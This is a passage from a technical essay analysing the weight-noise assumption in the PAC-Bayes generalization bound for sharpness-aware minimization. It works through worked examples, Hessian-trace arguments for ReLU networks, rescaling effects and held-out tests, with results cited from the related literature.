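At this smaller scale, the KL divergence is about 6.4 million, or 128 for each training example. The complexity term is about 16, or 8 with a more careful last step that avoids the doubling. Both values are vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The proof sets aside the case ‖w‖² > ρ²(e^(4n/k) − 1), because the bound then exceeds 1 and is trivially true. With the numbers above, this case covers every network whose weight vector is longer than about 0.024, including the example network, whose weight vector is more than a thousand times that length.

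A different ρ would not make the bound informative for large networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If ρ is at most ‖w‖, the logarithm in the theorem is at least ln 2, so the complexity term is at least sqrt(k ln 2/(n−1)). With 50,000 examples, this exceeds 1 when the network has more than about 72,000 weights. If ρ is larger than ‖w‖, the ball around w contains every weight vector close enough to zero. Shrinking a ReLU network's weights toward zero, with suitable scaling of its additive constants, leaves its predictions unchanged, so the ball contains a shrunken copy of every network with the same architecture. Large networks can fit arbitrary labels, so one of these copies gets every training example wrong, and the worst-case training error is 1.

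The bound is therefore vacuous at every ρ for a large ReLU network when the loss is the error rate. The theorem can still suggest a useful training objective, which is how Foret and colleagues use it. They note that the form of the complexity term depends heavily on the details of the proof, and they replace it with an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖² whose strength the user tunes. The resulting algorithm has a good empirical record but no numerical guarantee.

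The tiny σ also makes the noise assumption very weak, because the noisy network and the trained network are almost the same. With a smooth loss and σ = 0.00005, a second-order expansion puts the effect of noise on the test loss at about 10^(−9) times the Hessian trace of the test loss. Even if that trace were −10,000, noise would lower the test loss by only about 0.00001. The assumption is much stronger at larger noise scales, where the bound could be below 1. In the running example, that means σ above about 0.064.

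### From a conjecture to a standard assumption

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) used the same assumption a year before the SAM paper, which Neyshabur co-authored. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* studied what happens when one resets a single layer of a trained network to its initial random weights. This has little effect for many layers but ruins the network for others, which the paper calls critical. The paper's bound takes advantage of the tolerant layers. It centres the prior on the initial weights and the posterior on a point between the initial and final weights, as close to the initial weights as the training error permits, with Gaussian noise added.

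Their PAC-Bayes theorem covers only this rewound and noisy network, and they point out that it is not quite a bound on the original one. To bound the original network's test error, they conjecture that "the test error does not improve" when one moves the weights back toward initialization and adds noise. They limit the conjecture to a realistic data distribution, a random initialization, and weights found by a known gradient-based method. A corollary then assumes the inequality. In an 18-layer image classifier, they found that test error rose steadily along the straight line from the final weights back to the initial ones, but this experiment did not test the effect of Gaussian noise.

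Their figures also show that a stronger version of the assumption gives a smaller complexity term. That term grows with the squared distance from initialization divided by the noise variance, summed over layers. With a noisy training error of at most 0.1 on CIFAR-10, this sum was 690,000 for this classifier without rewinding and 220,000 with it, which gives complexity terms of about 1.86 and 1.05 in their corollary. The second is smaller because the posterior is closer to the prior, but the assumption then has to cover a larger change to the network. Both values are somewhat optimistic, because Chatterji and colleagues perturbed one layer at a time and the corollary requires noise in all the layers at once.

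Chatterji and colleagues wanted to rank architectures more than to certify them, and even a vacuous bound can be used for ranking. Across nine architectures on CIFAR-10, their measure had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the actual generalization error, compared with 0.42 for the version without rewinding.

The SAM proof uses the same approach, and its earlier version uses the same list of prior variances. The SAM paper turns the explicit conjecture into a hypothesis of a theorem and explains it in one sentence, which later papers cite.

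Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, adapted the theorem to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. Because the nodes are not independent draws, Wu and colleagues start from a different PAC-Bayes bound. The theorem in their main text has no condition on the test loss. The version in the supplement does, and they describe it as the same assumption as in the SAM paper, but they assume only that *there exists* a noise covariance Σ for which noise does not lower the loss. Read literally, this is always true, since Σ = 0 adds no noise. The proof needs the inequality for a specific covariance, with standard deviation σ = ρ/m on every weight, where m is at least the square root of the number of weights. Wu and colleagues write this relation between σ and ρ explicitly, while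 the SAM paper leaves it to the reader.

Their experiments also illustrate the condition on the training side. They point out that a larger ρ shrinks the complexity term, which would favour large perturbations. But on a dataset with two linearly separable classes, a network trained against perturbations with ρ = 0.5 reached an accuracy of 0.97, while one trained with ρ = 2.5 did no better than guessing, because the perturbed loss was so flat that training stalled. They addressed this by leaving the last layers unperturbed or mixing in the ordinary loss.

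Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose a measure of flatness based on how unevenly the curvature of the loss is spread across directions. Two of their results assume L_D(w) ≤ L_D(w+δ), where δ is "the perturbation". They explain this condition in nearly the same words as the SAM paper, but omit the average over the noise. If the condition must hold for every small δ, it is much stronger than the averaged version, because it requires w to be a local minimum of the test loss. Training minimizes the training loss, so a smooth test loss will almost always have some slope at the solution, and a small step down that slope lowers it. The averaged version avoids this problem because the first-order effects of symmetric noise cancel.

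Their proofs seem to need only an averaged version of the noise assumption, but with other kinds of noise. In one proof, the posterior is uniform over an ellipsoid that is long in the flat directions of the training loss and short in the sharp ones. Knowing whether Gaussian noise of equal variance on every weight lowers the test loss doesn't settle whether this noise does. The other proof multiplies a layer's weights by a random matrix. It also applies Hoeffding's inequality to w as if w did not depend on the training set, so even if the noise assumption holds, the result covers only weights fixed in advance.

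Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, reuse the assumption in its original averaged form, with an explicit σ. They criticize the SAM bound as effective only for the 0-1 loss. The proof works for any loss between 0 and 1, but the criticism has some force, because the loss that SAM minimizes in practice, the cross-entropy, has no upper limit. Their own theorem covers any bounded loss and skips the maximum over a ball. They expand the noisy training loss to second order and limit the Hessian trace by k times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. (The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along its principal directions, and their sum is the trace.) The bound then contains the term

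(kσ²/2) × (largest eigenvalue) + Ck³σ³/6,

where C limits the third derivatives. Luo and colleagues conclude that reducing the largest eigenvalue is crucial for generalization.

At σ = 0.064, where the running example's complexity term drops to 1, the bound multiplies the largest eigenvalue by about 2,000 and C by about 4 × 10^13. Foret and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of about 24 for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained in the ordinary way and 1.0 for the same architecture trained with SAM. Even an eigenvalue of 1.0 would add about 2,000 to a bound on a loss that never exceeds 1. Most of that is excess, because the theorem treats every direction as if it were as curved as the sharpest one. The trace, which appears in the derivation just before this step, gives a tighter bound, so the argument supports the trace at least as well as the largest eigenvalue.

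### Average noise or worst-case perturbation

The SAM proof also loosens its bound by replacing the average loss under noise with the worst loss in a ball. The step is valid because an average is never larger than a maximum. But if we choose a training objective for its small bound, the average is the better choice. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) make this objection in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, writing that the theory in fact motivates people to "directly minimize the average case sharpness".

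Taking the maximum loosens the bound by more than the gap between the two training losses suggests, because it also ties the noise scale σ to ρ. Without the last step of the proof, we can increase σ until the noisy training error starts to rise. At σ = 0.1, the complexity term in the running example is 0.66. Reaching the same σ with the maximum would require a ρ of about 100, more than three times the length of the weight vector. A ball of this radius contains networks that get everything wrong, even though the trained network may withstand a random perturbation of the same length.

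Ujváry, Telek and colleagues (2022) relate SAM to variational inference, which trains a Gaussian distribution over the weights much as Dziugaite and Roy did. They write SAM's objective as the worst loss over perturbations in the ellipsoid where Gaussian noise of a given covariance typically lies, while variational inference uses the average loss there. They also propose a hybrid of the two methods.

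If the bound explained SAM's success, random perturbations should work at least as well as adversarial ones. Foret and colleagues tested this by training a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and replacing SAM's uphill step with a step of fixed length in a random direction. Adversarial perturbations gave higher test accuracy than random ones.

This result counts against the explanation, but comparing steps of equal length favors the adversarial ones. Near a minimum, a perturbation of length ρ along the sharpest direction raises the training loss by ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. A random perturbation of the same length raises it on average by ρ²/(2k) times the trace, because it is spread over all k directions. With a million weights, a largest eigenvalue of 24 and a trace of, say, 1,000, the adversarial effect is 24,000 times as large. So random steps of length 0.05 barely change the training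 loss. The ablation shows that adversarial steps work better at a small radius, but it can't rule out that much longer random steps would also work well.

Other results in the same paper also fit poorly with the theorem. SAM finds its perturbation with a single gradient step, which only approximates the maximum. When Foret and colleagues used five steps on CIFAR-10, the estimated sharpness rose from 0.17 to 2.26, so the search had come much closer to the true worst case, but the test error stayed at 2.77%. On CIFAR-100, the extra steps reduced test error slightly, from 16.72% to 16.60%.

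The number of examples that share a perturbation matters more. The theorem uses one perturbation for the entire training set, but in practice SAM computes a separate one for each group of m examples, where m is the batch size or the share of the batch that one processor handles. In experiments with a small residual network on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues found that smaller values of m tended to give better test accuracy. Sharpness measured with a small m, which they call m-sharpness, also predicted generalization better than the full-training-set sharpness in their theorem.

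The theorem does not explain this, and if anything it points the other way. The worst perturbation for the whole training set does at most as much damage as separate worst perturbations for each group, because every group can then have the one that hurts it most. So, for the same ρ,

E[L_S(w+ε)] − 1/√n ≤ worst loss, one perturbation for all ≤ average of the worst losses, one perturbation per group,

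and the right-hand side grows as the groups get smaller. The bound remains valid with any of these in the role of the training term, but it is loosest for the small groups, which perform best.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, conclude that the justifications based on the PAC-Bayes bound and flat minima are "incomplete" and that the success of m-sharpness is unexplained. Their conference slides name worst-case perturbations and a small m as the key components of the method, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) also calls both essential for the improvement. The 2022 criticism is hard to dispute, because an argument that supports random noise or full-batch perturbations just as strongly can't explain why small-batch adversarial ones work.

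Wen and colleagues share the criticism but offer a partial reply. They separate three quantities that the SAM paper treats as one, and work out which of the solutions with minimal training loss each one favours when ρ is very small.

| Sharpness | Perturbation of length ρ | Solution that it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-direction | the one that raises the loss most | smallest largest eigenvalue |
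| Ascent-direction | one step along the gradient | smallest value of the lowest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Average-direction | random, averaged over all directions | smallest Hessian trace |

SAM is designed to reduce worst-direction sharpness, appears to reduce sharpness along the gradient, and has a generalization bound based on average-direction sharpness. Wen and colleagues prove that full-batch SAM does reduce worst-direction sharpness, because the gradient gradually aligns with the sharpest direction during training. They also prove that SAM with a batch of one example reduces average-direction sharpness.

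Their toy example shows why. The loss is F₁x₃² + F₂x₄², where F₁ and F₂ are positive functions of two other weights, x₁ and x₂, with F₁ always larger. Every point with x₃ = x₄ = 0 has zero loss, and F₁ and F₂ set the curvature there. All the methods reach zero loss quickly and then drift along the set of solutions. Full-batch SAM drifts to where F₁ is smallest. If each term is the loss of a separate example, SAM with a batch of one drifts to where F₁ + F₂ is smallest. The first example is curved only along x₃, so its worst perturbation raises its loss by about ρ²F₁, and the second's raises its loss by about ρ²F₂. The average of the two increases is about ρ²(F₁ + F₂)/2, which is proportional to the trace of the Hessian.

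This suggests a way to reconcile the ablation with the bound. Suppose each example's loss is curved in only one direction, as in the toy example. Then perturbing the weights by a separate worst-case step of length ρ for each example raises the training loss by ρ²/2 times the Hessian trace. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight raises it by σ²/2 times the trace, so the two penalties are equal when σ = ρ. Small-batch SAM with ρ = 0.05 would then act somewhat like Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 on each of the million weights. That noise vector has length about 50, while the random steps in the ablation have length 0.05. At σ = 0.05 the complexity term in the running example is 1.24, which is still vacuous but much closer to a useful value than 16.

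The estimate is rough. A second-order expansion is doubtful for a noise vector longer than the weight vector, and Wen and colleagues prove their results only for very small ρ and learning rates, with minimizers that form a smooth connected surface. Their alignment result may not hold for the batch sizes people use, which fall between one example and the full training set. Luo and colleagues measured the alignment between SAM's perturbation and the sharpest direction in realistic training and often found it poor. If small-batch SAM does behave like noise of standard deviation 0.05, the PAC-Bayes argument for it needs the noise assumption at 0.05, where it is no longer a mild assumption.

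## For which loss functions can noise not lower the test error?

For some losses, the assumption that noise does not lower the test error on average follows from the shape of the loss alone. For neural networks it doesn't, but we can narrow down mathematically where the assumption can fail.

### Convex losses

A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Such a function also never runs below its tangents. So if the test loss is convex in the weights, there is a slope vector g for which

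L_D(w+ε) ≥ L_D(w) + g·ε for every ε.

The noise has mean zero, so g·ε averages to zero, and averaging both sides over the noise gives E[L_D(w+ε)] ≥ L_D(w). This is Jensen's inequality, and it proves the noise assumption at every w, trained or not, for any noise with mean zero.

Linear classifiers with the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) are convex in this sense. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, point out that the argument does not apply to typical neural networks and can fail even for linear classifiers. Their example is symmetric losses, which researchers use when some training labels are wrong. A loss is symmetric if its sum over all possible labels does not depend on the classifier's outputs. If every term in that sum were convex, each would also be concave,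 because it equals a constant minus the other terms. Only linear functions are both convex and concave, so a symmetric loss that is not linear in the outputs cannot be convex. The error rate is also symmetric, since with ten classes nine of the ten possible labels always count as mistakes.

The PAC-Bayes theorem used so far requires a loss between 0 and 1, which excludes every useful loss that is convex in the weights. A convex function that rises anywhere along a line keeps rising at least as fast, so it has no upper limit unless it is constant. Even for linear models, the argument therefore has to start from a PAC-Bayes bound for unbounded losses.

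### Average curvature

For a smooth test loss that isn't convex, we can work out the effect of noise by adding it in many small steps. A Gaussian of variance σ² is the sum of many independent Gaussians of tiny variance ds. One such step from a point v changes the loss by about

√ds ∇L_D(v)·Z + (ds/2) ZᵀHZ,

where Z is a standard Gaussian vector and H is the Hessian at v. The slope term averages to zero, as before. In the second term, the products Z_iZ_j average to 1 when i = j and to 0 otherwise, which leaves (ds/2) ΔL_D(v), where Δ denotes the Hessian trace. Averaging over the noise added so far and summing the steps gives

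E[L_D(w+ε)] − L_D(w) = ½ ∫₀^{σ²} E[ΔL_D(w+√s Z)] ds.

This is the heat equation, with the loss as the initial temperature and the noise variance as time. Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster (2023) use it in *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* to analyse a training method that runs gradient descent on a noise-averaged loss.

The noise assumption holds exactly when the integral is not negative. For small σ, the trace barely changes over the range of the noise, so the right-hand side is about (σ²/2) × (Hessian trace of the test loss). Only the sign of the trace matters here, whereas its size mattered for the training loss.

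The assumption can hold even if w is not a minimum of the test loss, because the slope averages out under the noise. It fails at the origin for the two-weight loss L = 0.3 + a² − 2b². Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each weight adds σ² on average through the a² term and subtracts 2σ² through the −2b² term, so the average loss falls from 0.3 to 0.3 − σ². Adding a slope such as 5a to L would not change this average.

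Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, assume that the Hessian of the test loss has a positive trace. They study networks for analog chips, whose stored weights fluctuate physically, and use the assumption to show that the test loss rises steadily with σ when σ is small, so a bound for heavier noise also holds for lighter noise. They expect the trace to be positive once training has converged, because most eigenvalues of the Hessian should be positive even at a saddle point. But the trace can be negative when most eigenvalues are positive. The loss 0.3 + a² + c² − 3b² rises in two directions and falls in one, and noise lowers it by σ² on average. Training also converges on the training loss, while the assumption is about the test loss.

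For larger noise, the trace at w is a poor guide to the change in test error, as a classifier with one weight shows. Suppose inputs x are uniform between 0 and 1, the true label is positive when x > 0.5, and the classifier predicts positive when x > t. Its test error is |t − 0.5|, the share of inputs between the two thresholds, which is 0.1 at t = 0.6. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to t raises the expected error to 0.1 × E|1+Z|, or about 0.117, where Z is standard normal. The small-σ formula predicts no change, because the error is linear in t near 0.6 and so has zero curvature there. The rise comes from the kink at 0.5, one standard deviation away, which about a sixth of the noise draws cross.

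In a large network, the relevant curvature can be much further away, because the noise vector can be longer than the weight vector itself.

The same classifier violates the assumption at t = 1, where it answers "negative" for every input and has the worst possible error, 0.5. Noise that raises t leaves the error unchanged and noise that lowers t reduces it, so the average error falls to about 0.460. More generally, Starnes and colleagues prove that if a non-constant function never exceeds some value M, its average under Gaussian noise is strictly below M at every point. A non-constant continuous loss that attains its maximum at some w therefore violates the assumption there. An error rate on a finite test set takes finitely many values, so it always attains its maximum, and noise lowers it there unless almost every other weight vector has the same error.

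So for neural networks with such losses, any proof of the assumption has to use some property of the weights that training returns.

### Networks with ReLU units

Plain ReLU networks come close to satisfying the curvature condition automatically when the loss ℓ is convex in the network's outputs f, as cross-entropy and squared error are. A plain network here consists only of weighted sums and ReLU units, and each of its weights belongs to a single layer.

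Fix one example and vary a single weight w_i. That weight multiplies a number on its way into a unit, and everything after it is weighted sums and ReLU units. The outputs are therefore piecewise linear in w_i. Unless the example sits exactly at a kink, a small change t in the weight moves the outputs from f to f + tv for some fixed vector v. A convex function has non-negative curvature along a straight line, so

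∂²ℓ/∂w_i² = vᵀ (∇²ℓ) v ≥ 0,

where ∇²ℓ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Hessian trace is the sum of these terms over all weights, so it is non-negative wherever the loss is differentiable. Averaging over examples does not change that.

The loss can still curve downward in some directions, because the trace doesn't include mixed derivatives. The two-weight network w₂ max(w₁x, 0) has squared error (w₁w₂ − 1)² on an example with input 1 and target 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 0.1, the Hessian of this error has trace 0.04 and eigenvalues 1.98 and −1.94.

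*Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) proves the stronger result that the loss is locally convex in all the weights of one layer together when the other layers are fixed. *Layer-wise Adaptive Step-Sizes for Stochastic First-Order Methods for Deep Learning* (2023) checks this on a small three-layer network trained on a citation dataset. Each layer's block of the Hessian had only positive eigenvalues, while the full Hessian also had some small negative ones. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) shows that, for one hidden layer and squared error, negative curvature can only come from mixed derivatives between layers.

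This does not prove the noise assumption, because the derivation excludes the kinks. For a single example, the kinks occupy a negligible part of weight space. But the test loss averages over a continuum of examples, and at any w some of them are at the kink of some unit. Averaging turns the kinks into ordinary curvature, which can be negative.

We can write down how much each unit contributes. Let u be the unit's input, a = max(u, 0) its output, and p the probability density of u at zero over the data. The slope of a jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0, so its second derivative is a spike there of total weight 1. Averaged over the data, the spike adds

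p × E[ (∂ℓ/∂a) ‖∇u‖² given u = 0 ]

to the trace, where ∇u is the gradient of u with respect to the weights. The squared length is never negative, so the sign comes from ∂ℓ/∂a. If a higher output from the unit would reduce the loss on the examples at its threshold, the contribution is negative.

For example, let a network output max(x+b, 0), with x uniform between −1 and 1. The target is always 1, the loss is squared error, and noise is added only to b. The curvature of the test loss in b has two parts. The unit is active on a share (1+b)/2 of the inputs, each with curvature 2, which contributes 1+b. At the kink, the input density is ½ and the loss has slope −2 in the output, which contributes −1. The total is b. At b = 0.5, noise with standard deviation 0.1 raises the test loss by 0.0025. At b = −0.5, the same noise lowers it by 0.0025, from 0.8958 to 0.8933, because the unit is inactive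 on three quarters of the inputs and noise sometimes activates it where it should already be active.

If the network fits an example exactly, ∂ℓ/∂a is zero and the example adds nothing to the kink term. Trained networks usually fit nearly all their training examples, but not all new ones. Negative curvature in the test loss must therefore come from new examples on which the loss can still be reduced.

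Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, study the hinge loss, which is zero once the correct class leads by a set amount and grows linearly below that. Each example's loss is then piecewise linear in any one weight when the others are held fixed. The Hessian trace is therefore exactly zero between the kinks, and noise changes the average loss only by moving the weights across kinks. Laurent and von Brecht also show that the loss has no local minimum away from the kinks, except where it is completely flat.

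Standard software for computing second derivatives ignores the kinks of ReLU units. For a plain ReLU network with a convex loss, it will compute a non-negative Hessian trace on any finite test set, even if noise lowers the test loss. The computed trace therefore cannot be used to detect a violation of the assumption in these networks, and one has to add noise to the weights and measure the loss instead.

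### Error rates, attention and normalization

The derivation does not cover the error rate, because the error rate is not convex in the outputs. For a single example, the error is constant except where it jumps, and the curvature of the test error depends on how densely the data lie around the classifier's boundary.

Noise can lower or raise the test error of a threshold classifier, depending on how the data are distributed. If t lies above the correct threshold, the test error is the probability mass between the two, its slope is the data density at t, and its curvature is the slope of that density. The curvature is zero for uniform data. Suppose instead that x follows a standard normal distribution, with the correct threshold at 0 and the classifier's at t = 1. The test error is 0.341. Noise of scale 0.5 on t lowers it to about 0.318 on average, because a shift toward the correct threshold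 corrects more inputs than an equal shift away from it misclassifies. If the data were sparse near the correct threshold and denser away from it, noise would raise the error. A well-trained classifier whose boundary runs through a gap between classes is in this second situation, but a given network is not guaranteed to be.

The derivation does not cover most modern architectures, even with a convex loss. Attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different words, weight their inputs by exponentials divided by a sum of exponentials, so their outputs are curved functions of many individual weights. Smooth alternatives to ReLU also introduce curvature. The general formula in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* contains the second derivative of the activation function multiplied by ∂ℓ/∂a. This is the kink term, except that with a smooth activation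 it can be nonzero at any input instead of only at the kink.

The argument also fails when a network uses a weight more than once. If two consecutive layers share one weight w, the output on an input of 1 is w² for positive w. With a target of 1, the squared loss is (w² − 1)², whose curvature is about −4 near w = 0.

Normalization layers rescale a unit's values to a standard size, so the loss does not depend on the length of the unit's incoming weight vector. Suppose a unit has two incoming weights, whose vector has length r, and the loss is a smooth function g(θ) of the vector's direction θ. The Hessian trace over these weights is g″(θ)/r². The slope g′ returns to its starting value after a full circle, so g″ averages to zero over the circle. Unless the loss is constant, the trace is therefore negative at some angles. Training may well avoid those angles, but the architecture does not prevent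 the weights from reaching them.

### Rescaling the layers

In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the network's function unchanged, because max(αz, 0) = α max(z, 0). But it changes the effect of weight noise with a fixed σ.

The network w₂ max(w₁x, 0) from above computes the same function at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), (3, 1/3) and (10, 0.1), and all three settings fit the example with input 1 and target 1 perfectly. Noise of scale σ on both weights raises the squared error by an average of σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴, ignoring the negligible chance that w₁ turns negative. The last column of the table shows the rise when the noise scale for each weight is instead 10% of that weight's size.

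| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Rise in loss, noise 0.1 on each weight | Rise in loss, noise 10% of each weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| (3, 1/3) | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1.000 | 0.020 |

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses this symmetry to argue against the idea that flat solutions generalize better. Rescaling divides the second derivatives for the incoming weights by α² and multiplies those for the outgoing weights by α². The right choice of α can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. With the usual Gaussian noise, flatness therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights represents the network.

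The noise assumption has the same weakness, because rescaling can change the sign of the trace. If all three weights of the unit in the kink example are free, its output is v·max(ux+b, 0). At u = 1, b = −0.5 and v = 1, the second derivatives of the test loss are 0.042 for u, −0.5 for b and 0.042 for v. Their sum, the trace, is −0.417, so a little noise lowers the test loss and the assumption fails. Doubling u and b and halving v gives the same function, but the trace becomes +0.052, so a little noise raises the test loss and the assumption holds.

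Scaling the noise to the weights makes its effect on the loss independent of how the weights are rescaled. If each weight has its own noise variance s_i, the change in loss for small noise is ½ Σ s_i ∂²L_D/∂w_i². When s_i is proportional to w_i², rescaling leaves every term in the sum unchanged. In the three-weight example, the weighted sum is −0.042 under both scalings, so noise lowers the loss in both and the assumption still fails. The Jensen's inequality argument also holds for scaled noise, as does the ReLU derivation, because it shows that each second derivative is individually non-negative.

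Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, derive scaled noise by choosing the variance that minimizes the PAC-Bayes bound. For a weight matrix W whose second derivatives sum to H, the best variance is proportional to ‖W‖/√H. In the two-weight example, moving from (1, 1) to (3, 1/3) triples the standard deviation of the noise on the first weight and divides that of the noise on the second by three, matching the change in the weights. Because one can rescale each hidden unit separately, they also use a separate factor for every row and column of a matrix.

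Their experiment used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. The correlation between sharpness and the generalization gap, the difference between test and training performance, was 0.71 when sharpness was measured by the ordinary Hessian trace and 0.91 with their rescaled measure. For the trained network itself, they say only that its test loss should be close to the noisy network's when noise barely raises the training loss.

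Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to SAM in *ASAM*. They replace the ball of perturbations with an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions of larger weights, and prove that rescaling does not change the worst loss inside it. The rank correlation between sharpness and the generalization gap rose from 0.17 to 0.64. With ASAM, a wide residual network reached 97.28% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.98% with SAM and 96.34% with ordinary training.

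These results support scaling the noise when the aim is to measure flatness, but they don't test whether scaled noise lowers the test error. The generalization theorem of Kwon and colleagues still assumes that plain Gaussian noise, with one σ for all weights, doesn't lower the test error. The proof can use plain noise because they add a small constant η to every weight's size, so the ellipsoid always contains a ball of radius ηρ. With their CIFAR-10 settings, η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, that radius is 0.005, a tenth of SAM's usual 0.05. Rescaling therefore doesn't change the sharpness in their bound, but it can change whether the bound's assumption holds.

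*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) shows that rescaling also affects the KL divergence. Even if the noise is scaled along with the two weights in the example, the divergence to a fixed Gaussian prior grows in proportion to α² for large α, while the noisy network behaves exactly as before. The paper therefore searches over all rescalings of the prior and posterior for the smallest divergence. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this typically cut the KL divergence to a quarter and the bound to half, and it made some vacuous bounds informative. The search leaves the noisy network's test error unchanged, so it does not affect whether the noise assumption holds.

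## How can the assumption be tested, and what do tests on image classifiers show?

Because neither the architecture nor a computed Hessian trace settles whether noise lowers a given network's test error, one has to measure it. The quantity to estimate is the rise in test loss under noise,

R = E[L_D(w+ε)] − L_D(w),

which is the Jensen gap with its sign reversed. The noise assumption holds when R is not negative.

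### A test on held-out data

To test the assumption, we can set aside m examples that played no part in training and draw J noise vectors at the noise scale of interest. We run the trained network and each of the J perturbed networks on these examples. For each example and each draw, we subtract the trained network's loss from the perturbed network's loss. The average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of R. Its error comes from the limited number of examples and draws.

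Testing both networks on the same examples makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose a trained network gets 600 of 10,000 test images wrong and one perturbed copy gets 640 wrong, a rise of 0.4 percentage points. If the two error rates came from separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be 0.34 points, and the rise could easily be chance. With shared images, the difference depends only on the images that exactly one network gets wrong. If 120 images go from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right, the standard error is about √200/10,000, or 0.14 points, so the rise is almost three standard errors.

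This calculation covers a single draw, while R is an average over all draws. Using only J draws gives an error of about the spread between draws divided by √J. In an experiment described below, the accuracy of noisy copies of one network had a standard deviation of 0.51 points at one noise scale and 3.05 points at a slightly larger one. Reducing this error to 0.14 points would take about 13 draws in the first case and 465 in the second. More draws take only computing time, but reducing the other error requires new data.

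A formal guarantee needs many more noise draws than an estimate. With ten draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.48 on the noisy network's error at 99% confidence, because it allows for the error varying as much as possible between draws. With 150,000 draws, the margin is 0.004. Dziugaite and Roy used that many for their bounds, as did Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

A finite test cannot show that R is at least zero, but it can put a lower limit on R. If R is at least −0.003, adding 0.003 to the noisy network's bound gives a valid bound for the trained network.

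The test has to use the same noise scale, noise shape, noise centre and loss as the bound. At the tiny σ that the SAM proof uses, for example, the test would pass easily, but the bound is vacuous. A result for the error rate does not carry over to cross-entropy. If somebody picks the noise scale after looking at the held-out results, the confidence level has to cover every scale they tried, for instance by testing each of 20 scales at δ/20.

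### ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100

Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured their test accuracy with Gaussian noise on the weights. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, a group of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image. They averaged each noisy result over ten noise draws and three training runs. They trained some of the networks with weight noise and others with SAM.

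| Training method | No noise | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.31 | 77.24 | 71.95 | 56.21 | 47.09 |
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | 78.86 | 77.64 | 75.77 | 67.11 | 50.12 |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 78.69 | 77.65 | 76.26 | 70.43 | 56.55 |
| Noise, σ = 0.08 | 77.05 | 76.24 | 75.15 | 70.96 | 61.36 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.15 | 78.71 | 75.27 | 64.36 | 53.61 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.34 | 71.04 | 66.98 | 50.85 | 19.02 |

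Accuracy fell at every step in all eleven training settings, including the five not shown here. The smallest drop from the noise-free accuracy was 0.81 percentage points, for the networks trained with σ = 0.08. Even if 500 of the 10,000 test images had switched between right and wrong, the standard error from the test set would be only 0.22 points, so noise clearly raises the test error of these networks.

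The size of the drops is less certain because Jacobson and colleagues kept the training epoch with the highest noisy test accuracy. If they chose a separate epoch for each noise level, which their description allows, the columns compare slightly different networks, and part of the drop at large σ would come from stopping earlier rather than from the noise. In a separate check, they plotted test error against σ for three settings of training noise and found that the error rose consistently over the whole range.

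The noise levels are also hard to compare with those in the running example. The published formula multiplies the variance by the largest weight, but making the noise a fixed fraction of the weights, which is the stated aim, requires multiplying the standard deviation by it. If the standard deviation was scaled this way and the largest weight in a filter is about four times a typical one, σ = 0.07 gives noise about 0.28 times as long as the weight vector. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so with a zero-centred prior and 50,000 training images the complexity term is about 12. It would drop below 1 only if the noise were more than seven times as long as the weight vector, and the network's predictions would then almost certainly be no better than chance. The measurements therefore support the noise assumption at noise scales where this kind of bound is vacuous.

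### Training with more noise than expected

Because their networks are meant for analog chips, the theorem of Jacobson and colleagues limits the noisy test loss. Let σ_test be the noise that the network will face in use and σ_train a larger noise scale. If the Hessian trace of the test loss is positive and both scales are small, then with high probability

noisy test loss at σ_test ≤ noisy training loss at σ_train + complexity term at σ_train.

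The proof uses the earlier point that, when the trace is positive, a bound for heavier noise also holds for lighter noise. Setting σ_test to zero gives a bound for the trained network, so the positive-trace condition is a small-σ version of the noise assumption.

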